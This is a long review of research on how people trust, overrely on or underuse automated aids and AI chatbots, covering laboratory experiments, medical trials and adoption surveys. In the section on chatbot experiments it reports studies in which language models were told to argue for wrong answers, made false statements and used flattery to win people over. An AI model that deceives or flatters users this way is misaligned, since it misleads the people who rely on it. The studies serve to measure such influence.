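Alan Wagner, a co-author, still described the work in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) as demonstrating that people tend to overtrust robots. The experiment supports a narrower claim. It had only 42 volunteers, divided between several versions of the procedure, and all of them knew they were taking part in university research. Some may have assumed that the organisers would not let a robot lead them into danger. The robot's earlier failure also concerned the way to a meeting room, and a volunteer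 could reasonably have thought that its evacuation route was a separate function that worked. Still, it is hard to explain why anyone would head for a dark room full of furniture unless the robot's directions had strongly influenced them.

### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments on forecasting seem to contradict this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether a human forecaster's or a statistical algorithm's future predictions would determine their reward. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

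Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers varied whether participants believed that the advice came from an algorithm or from other people. They measured its influence with a standard ratio:

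weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, reads advice of 80 and settles on 75 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Ordinary participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They did the same when forecasting how popular songs would be and how attracted two people would be to each other.

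What the participants knew explains much of the conflict. Logg's participants received advice from an algorithm whose errors they had not seen. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the people who turned away from the algorithm had seen it make forecasting errors. Those who hadn't seen it forecast were more willing to choose it, so both sets of experiments show a fair amount of trust in an untested algorithm. Dzindolet's students lost trust in the same way within a single experiment.

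Reliance on an aid also depends on the alternative. Algorithm appreciation weakened when Logg's participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made the professionals less accurate. Lee's equation would predict both results, since people who are confident in their own judgement need more trust in an aid before they will use it.

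Control may explain some of the remaining difference. Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the advice, whereas those in *Algorithm Aversion* had to commit to one forecaster. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Users can also edit the output of most chatbots and office assistants, so people will probably object to these less than to a program that makes the decision itself.

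The experiments discussed so far differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What people knew of the aid's errors | Alternative to the aid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg's advice studies | They had seen none | Their own first estimate | They gave more weight to an algorithm than to people |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Some had watched it make forecasts | A human forecaster | Those who had watched it were less likely to choose it |
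| Dzindolet's soldier task | They saw errors during the task | Their own eyesight | They lost trust unless they had an explanation |
| Skitka's flight task | They had a warning, and could see errors only by checking | Gauges that were always right | They followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute's robot | Some had just seen it fail | A marked exit | Nearly all followed it |

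*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites studies in which people gave more weight to forecasts from human experts than to those from algorithms, apparently without having seen the algorithm fail, so seeing errors does not explain every result. It also cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The type of human adviser probably makes a difference, because Logg compared algorithms with ordinary people, while the forecast studies compared them with experts.

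This explanation fits Skitka's result better than the robot experiment. A busy student who doesn't look at the gauge never learns that the instruction was wrong, but the robot's failures were obvious and people followed it anyway. Explaining their behavior requires appealing to urgency and authority, which the researchers proposed after the experiment and did not test separately.

If users lose trust in an aid only when they notice its errors, they may stop trusting a good aid whose mistakes are obvious and keep trusting a worse one whose mistakes are hard to see. Verification can therefore do some harm, because people who see an algorithm's published errors may go back to human judgement that is worse. *Algorithm Aversion* suggests that publishing the human's errors alongside will not always prevent this.

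### Which results have held up

Experiments have found automation bias in students working alone, students working in pairs and airline pilots, but overlapping groups of researchers ran most of those experiments. Lee's finding that use depends on trust and self-confidence held when the type of fault changed. The proposed order in which trust develops has had less support in repeats of Muir and Moray's dairy experiment, such as *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021).

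Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments with AI advice from 2018 onward, so their review does not cover the older work. Of the 729 results their search returned, only 22 papers measured appropriate reliance in a way that met their criteria. They found no reliable remedy for overreliance or underreliance. The measures researchers tried, such as explaining the AI's advice, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their monitor while following its mistakes.

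### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to people who use an aid for years. Skitka's students spent little more than an hour with the monitor, and each session in the 2019 driving study took 75 minutes. People don't lose a skill or forget how the work was done before in that time, so the results could understate overreliance at work. They could also overstate it, because users had no time to learn an aid's weak spots, as they might after a year of daily use.

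Failures were also unusually frequent in the laboratory. Skitka's monitor failed on 12 events in 100, while a commercial system might fail once in several thousand. Rare failures give users less practice at catching them, so the omission rate with such a system could be higher than 41 per cent. But a rare failure may also surprise users more and make them more careful for some time afterwards.

The students in Skitka's study had gauges that were always right and could be read at a glance. A recruiter who uses a program to rank job applicants has no such check, because the only way to find out whether a rejected applicant would have done well is to hire them. The experiments measure how often people fail to check when checking is quick and conclusive, so they don't show how people behave when checking takes hours or is impossible.

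Real stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in these experiments. Most participants were students who would lose nothing if the simulated aircraft went off course. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. Professionals who answer for their mistakes might check more carefully, although the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a realistic simulator knew the correct procedure. Those pilots also knew that their mistakes would not hurt anyone.

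## Experiments with AI chatbots

The aids in the older experiments gave people a prompt, a number or a direction to follow. A chatbot also gives reasons and replies to objections, which could help people notice its mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which they set how often a language model would be right and counted how often people followed it.

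### An adviser with a known record

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were so hard that participants in the first experiment got 49 per cent right, about the same as guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model, except in part of the last experiment. Jones and colleagues instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make false statements. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

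In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always opposed the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. Some people would have switched anyway, so the researchers estimated a chance rate of switching of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence in the original answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This rate falls from one half for a participant with no confidence to zero for one who is certain.

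The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second repeated it with 128 students but without this feedback. In both, the final question was one that participants felt unsure about, so the chance rate was about 40 per cent. In the third, the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students received feedback. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong and the chance rate was about 3 per cent. The fourth compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers.

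| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, if adviser had always been right | Switched, if adviser had been right half the time | Switched, if adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of final answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of final answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure of final answer, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: sure of final answer, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
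| 4: sure of final answer, GPT-5 as adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: sure of final answer, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the third experiment could easily be chance. Participants had some ability to recognise false claims. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, they accepted 84 per cent of true claims that contradicted them and only 57 per cent of false ones. But rejecting a false claim did not make them warier of the adviser the next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

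Participants relied heavily on the adviser from the start, and their reliance fell only when they had evidence of errors. The researchers had expected them to start out wary and trust the adviser more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, people adopted GPT-5's answer in 83 per cent of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90 per cent, an increase too small to rule out chance. In the first experiment, where feedback exposed the errors, the always-wrong adviser persuaded participants in 56 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth.

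A good record may still increase reliance. In an unplanned comparison, the researchers matched the conversations for how often the adviser's claim was true, and a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74 to 90 per cent. The evidence that reliance starts high is therefore stronger than the evidence that it cannot rise.

Participants gave the consistently wrong adviser an average of only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 per cent followed it. Their choice could be defended on the grounds that they had little idea of the answer themselves and that a strong first impression fades slowly. The user in the earlier invented example, who began by expecting 90 per cent accuracy, would still expect 64 per cent after noticing four errors in a row. But the participants' low ratings don't fit this defence well.

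### People and bare answers as rivals to the model

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paid some of them to act as advisers to the others. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 per cent of the time and with a human adviser 65 per cent of the time. These averages include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. The gap was larger in first disagreements, with 83 per cent for GPT-5 and 50 per cent for human advisers.

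The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and had to defend an answer that the researchers assigned to them. In 48 per cent of conversations, this was the opposite of their own answer. The experiment shows that a language model is more persuasive than an unprepared stranger, but a doctor or a teacher might do much better. Participants did not know in advance whether their adviser was a person, but 94 per cent of those who had talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI system afterwards.

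In the third experiment, one group of students saw a single line attributed to an "LLM Assistant" (large language model) instead of having a conversation. The line named an answer and gave no reasons. Of this group, 17 per cent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. Reasons and replies in fluent prose therefore more than doubled people's acceptance of a false claim that they had been almost certain was untrue.

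Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, although a model may also flatter people because they are starting to agree with it. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was still very persuasive. Participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

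These experiments leave large gaps. The participants in the first three were students at a single American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth had a broader sample but gave everyone feedback, so the only evidence of what happens without feedback comes from the students. All five conversations took place in one session, and in the first experiment they lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. The model was also instructed to mislead people, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes mistakes without instructions to defend them. Real users may find it easier to get a chatbot to correct an error, if they suspect one.

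### Members of the public with medical questions

The students discussed questions that the researchers had worded. People who consult a chatbot about their health have to describe the problem themselves, and they may not know which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024.

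Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including pneumonia, gallstones and a bleed around the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five responses ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. One group used the language model GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

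The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models did much worse. The table shows where the information about conditions was lost.

| Share of cases in which | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
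| The model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. About 43 per cent of participants chose the right response whether or not they had a chatbot, and most of the errors underestimated how serious the condition was.

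Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of these participants added symptoms later. When the model suggested the right condition, participants often did not choose it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were right, so their selection was barely better than a random pick from the model's suggestions.

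The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care. A patient who followed the first reply would have been overrelying on the chatbot, but the trial as a whole contains at least as much underreliance. It also contains cases where the user never gave the model the facts, which neither term covers.

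The trial also compared these results with two ways of testing a medical chatbot without human participants. Scores on medical-exam questions about the same conditions poorly predicted how users would do. In several cases, a model scored more than 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. In the second test, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, but they had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. A developer who relied on either test would have expected the product to help.

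In the experiment in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, by contrast, people working with document-searching assistants did better than the assistants alone. One possible reason for the difference is that a patient has information the model lacks but doesn't know which parts are important.

Participants in the medical trial read about an illness they did not have, and each earned £2.25. A person frightened by real symptoms might describe them more fully, or less clearly. Developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. A newer model might recover some of the missing information by asking better questions, but only another trial with real users could show whether it does.

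### Doctors shown wrong advice

Doctors should be better than the public at rejecting bad medical advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial to measure how far they follow a chatbot that is wrong, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group saw recommendations without errors, while the other saw recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients.

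Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had sound advice on three of the patients, so the errors probably lowered scores on the other three by more than the average suggests. If the groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the remaining cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so a good part of the harm came from advice that doctors had chosen to look at.

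The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it could not establish whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

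Experience protects doctors to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

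The aid in that experiment misled the most experienced readers more than half the time, even though it was not a chatbot and gave no arguments. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave it the same kind of clean record that made students in the chatbot experiments more willing to accept a later false claim. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training protected radiology residents against automation bias, but its simulation had only 20 residents and used written cases instead of images.

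Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, where radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

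*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 in patient care found a modest improvement in doctors' performance. It also notes that most trials use written cases or structured tasks. In a written case, someone has already separated the relevant facts from the rest, which a doctor in a consultation still has to do. Doctors might spot faulty advice more easily with the patient in the room, or less easily if they are busy asking questions.

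The trials' results differ because they measure different things. Those with planted errors measure how much damage wrong advice does, but at error rates of 30 to 50 per cent, which few hospitals would knowingly tolerate. The comparisons with a model working alone measure how much good advice doctors fail to use when the model is usually right. A hospital needs both figures, and the model's error rate on its own patients, to know whether its doctors will do better with the system.

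### Users who rely too little

Skilled people who get plenty of feedback may rely on AI too little. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent.

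Both figures are low, and the teams did better overall than either the people or the AI systems alone. The conditions were close to ideal for learning, because the players knew the subject, cared about winning, and could see over the tournament whether the AI systems' answers were correct. Their error rate in this part of the game fell from 28 to 18 per cent over the rounds. The students who received no feedback and followed a consistently wrong adviser had none of these advantages.

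Much of the underreliance occurred when one of the AI teammates gave the same wrong answer the team had started with. In those cases, the team missed the correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. These misses could equally count as overreliance on the AI teammate that was wrong, so the totals warrant some caution.

Teams showed the opposite pattern when they could not check an answer first. In another part of the game, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the team had muted it, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams muted it too late in 73 per cent of cases and too early in 18 per cent, although muting too early was the larger misjudgement when it happened. Eight of the nine teams still scored more points than they would have if they had never muted their AI teammates.

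People also report more caution when a system would act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose one of three AI advisers, or none, for everyday moral dilemmas. Participants chose none 12 per cent of the time when the task was to consult an adviser, and 38 per cent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, and the trivia players' slowness to mute suggests that people may be less cautious once the system is running.

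Confidence may grow through use even when nobody checks the results. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day, with a bonus for the most complete plan. In a study of 200 people, those who asked for AI advice tended to have more confidence in the AI system and less in themselves, as Lee's work on the pasteurisation plant would predict. In a second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received AI advice. Seeing the advice raised their confidence in both the AI system and themselves.

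Careful work did not justify the increase in confidence. The researchers had removed one key step from each AI-generated plan, and participants who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step. The increase in confidence complicates the claim that trust in AI only falls. The students in the chatbot experiments did not rely on the adviser more as the conversations went on, but Colombatto and colleagues measured how confident people felt, which can change without any change in behaviour. If greater confidence eventually affects behaviour, a person who uses a chatbot for a year might come to check it less, but neither set of experiments lasted long enough to test this.

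### Remedies for users

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial in Pakistan, tested a remedy for automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation with a coloured traffic light. Three other language models from different families produced the rating. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

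The table compares this with the other remedies for which the experiments provide some evidence.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users the right answer soon afterwards (Jones and colleagues, third experiment) | Acceptance of a false claim fell from 48% to 21% if the adviser had always been wrong, but rose from 38% to 67% if it had always been right | Somebody must know the answer |
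| Stating the model's accuracy and rating each answer (Qazi and colleagues) | Diagnostic scores 7.6 points higher | Three more models must assess each answer |
| Showing the model's own confidence (Gor and colleagues) | When people and AI disagreed, the confidence score was almost no help in choosing | Cheap to display, but only useful if accurate |
| Explaining the answer (Gor and colleagues) | People abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues | Time to read it, and a risk that it persuades when wrong |
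| Making users answer first | Not compared with a version without it | Users do the work before they see the advice |

Feedback has the largest effects, but one of them is harmful. Students who learned from feedback that an adviser was reliable then followed it more readily when it was wrong about something they had known. Their reliance matched the adviser's record, but a good record doesn't show which answers are wrong. Feedback is also often missing or unclear outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may arrive late or depend on many other causes.

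The rating of each answer is the only one of these remedies that flags a particular error before the user acts on it. The trial tested the rating and the benchmark figure together, so their separate effects are unknown. It also relied on errors that the researchers had planted. Three other models may spot planted errors well but natural ones much less well, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could make doctors trust it more. The physicians' gain is about half the loss that faulty advice caused among their colleagues in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are only loosely comparable.

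A model's stated confidence is easy to display, but the trivia tournaments show that it can mislead users. On one question, an AI system gave a wrong answer with 93 per cent confidence, while another gave the right answer with 87 per cent. A user who chose the more confident answer would have lost the point. Before users could rely on these figures, a developer would need to show that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time, which is itself a form of verification.

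Explanations have the most mixed record. Raees and Papangelis's review found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance worsened it almost as often as they improved it, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Gor and colleagues offer a reason. Superficial features of an explanation, such as quotations, influenced players more than coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question, which predicted whether an AI answer was right. Explanations probably help most when users can check them, as players could when an explanation pointed to a clue in the question.

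Making users answer first has the least direct evidence of the remedies, although both the trivia tournaments and the chatbot experiments required it of everyone. It did not stop students from following an adviser that was always wrong. People who began with the right answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were, so answering first probably protects those who already know something about the subject. It may do the opposite for those who start out wrong, as it did for trivia teams whose AI teammate agreed with them. Answering first also takes away much of the time saved, which is often why people wanted the chatbot.

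## Surveys and usage figures: who relies and who checks

Researchers can plant an error in a laboratory study and count how many people follow it, but they can't do this for the hundreds of millions of people who now use AI at home and at work. Most of the evidence about those people comes from user counts, which measure how fast use has spread, and from surveys, in which people also report whether they trust the output and whether they check it. Survey results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

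### How far use has spread

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent.

Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page reports a survey of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, in which 58 per cent said they intentionally used AI at work and a third used it weekly or daily. People also ask chatbots about their health. Carson and colleagues cite a finding that 30 per cent of chatbot interactions during the pandemic concerned COVID-19, though this is a poor guide to what people ask in an ordinary year.

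The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 firms every two weeks, rotating through a panel of 1.2 million. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to EIG, an American think tank. The Bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17 per cent. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, published by the St. Louis Fed, a branch of the US central bank, attributes the jump to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed, so joining the two series would show a surge that did not happen.

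Use has kept growing under the new wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the share of firms using AI at 18 per cent for November 2025 to January 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison averaged the latest six surveys for firms of each size. His figure for firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7 per cent in early October 2026, up from about 30 per cent in February. For firms with one to four employees, it was 23.3 per cent. No size group was below 21 per cent, so the national figure must have been at least that, and probably not much more, because most firms are small.

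On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this is the new name for AI. If the results change sharply, the new wording could again be a cause.

A firm can answer yes to the Census question after using AI once in two weeks to draft an advertisement, so the survey measures use of AI more than reliance on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years.

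Among small businesses, too, using AI is more common than depending on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had taken part in the bank's American business programme and may be keener on new tools than most. Of these owners, 86 per cent used AI, up from 56 per cent in 2024. Only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. But 74 per cent of those using it had no formal policy for employees' use of it, which leaves each employee to decide what to check.

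### Who checks the output

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, using representative sampling. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, paid for part of it. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66 per cent of people used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. The study also found that 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56 per cent were making mistakes in their work because of AI.

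People rarely admit to carelessness they aren't guilty of, so these admissions are more credible than claims of good conduct would be. But the main figure for unchecked reliance doesn't distinguish someone who once skipped a check on something trivial from someone who never checks. The figure for mistakes is probably too low, because people who don't check the output often won't find out that it was wrong.

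In the survey, 66 per cent of people use AI regularly and 46 per cent are willing to trust it. If both figures concern the same kind of AI, at least 20 per cent use it without being willing to trust it. But they may concern different kinds, because Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of four subjects for the questions on attitudes: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Somebody could consistently, and perhaps sensibly, use a chatbot every day and say they would not trust AI because they were thinking of software that rejects job applicants.

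Software developers are a useful comparison because they can often check AI's work by running it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how far they trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
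| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Nearly half of the developers trust output that they can easily verify. This is a good rule if they then verify it, but the question didn't cover whether they do. Their use of AI is at least consistent with the rule. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or repair the live systems that customers depend on.

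### Whether trust has fallen as use has risen

Earlier editions of the developer survey are the usual evidence that developers' trust in AI tools falls while their use of them rises. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) gives the figures for use and general opinion up to 2025, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) gives those for trust in accuracy. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2 per cent of developers use no AI tools, which puts use in 2026 at 82.8 per cent.

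| Share of respondents who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | About 83% |
| View them favourably | 72.0% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| View them unfavourably | 6.4% | 20.4% | 21.5% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% | No comparable question |

From 2024 to 2025, use of AI rose by 17 percentage points and trust in its accuracy fell by 10. Part of the fall in trust may be due to a neutral option added to the 2025 questionnaire, which probably attracted some people who would otherwise have said they trusted AI a little. But the new option cannot explain why the share with an unfavourable view tripled.

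The 2026 results support neither of two opposite claims made about them. Stack Overflow announced that more than 87 per cent of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but that figure combines the four answers that begin "I trust it", including one limited to low-risk tasks. Someone who said in the 2025 survey that they distrusted AI's accuracy could easily have chosen that answer a year later. TechRadar reported growing distrust, but unfavourable views rose by only about one point.

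Another reason for caution is that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so its respondents are not a random sample of developers, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The question about use also changed in 2026. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90 per cent used coding agents (AI tools that write and change code themselves) at work at least weekly and 68 per cent used them daily, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). In Stack Overflow's survey the same year, 66 per cent used coding assistants or agents at all.

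Both the 47-country study and the developer surveys show heavy use of AI but limited trust in it. The evidence that trust is falling is weaker because it comes mostly from comparing two years.

### Why people use what they doubt

One explanation for why developers use AI tools they distrust is that they can run the code and throw it away if it doesn't work. This fits their preference for familiar code, but it can understate the effort of fixing errors. The Decoder reports that most developers in the 2025 survey spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected.

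Employers may also push people to use AI whatever they think of it. The evidence is thin because the figures on use and trust do not show why people use AI. In Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), the software engineer Marc Backes says the pressure on him comes from the industry, not his manager: "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind". In the Melbourne survey, almost half of the people who used AI at work admitted to using it inappropriately, which suggests that much use of AI at work goes beyond what employers want. Stack Overflow's data would allow a rough test, since more than 2,200 of its respondents in 2026 worked alone. If pressure from employers were the main reason people use AI they distrust, these respondents should use it less than employees who trust it equally little. However, some of them may have gone freelance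 only because AI made it practical, which would distort the comparison.

A third possibility is that people have doubts and do not act on them. Students in the chatbot experiments did this when they followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable. People who ignore their doubts would skip checks even on important work, whereas people who skip them only because mistakes are easy to fix would do so only when little was at stake. The 56 per cent who reported mistakes at work are some evidence that people skip checks on important work, although that figure does not distinguish an awkward email from a wrong invoice. The ease of fixing mistakes probably explains most of the gap between trust and use among developers. It is a less convincing explanation for office workers, who often have no quick way of testing a summary or a forecast.

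Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard". Scepticism can be a safeguard only if sceptical developers check more, and the survey did not measure whether they do.

### Sectors that adopt slowly

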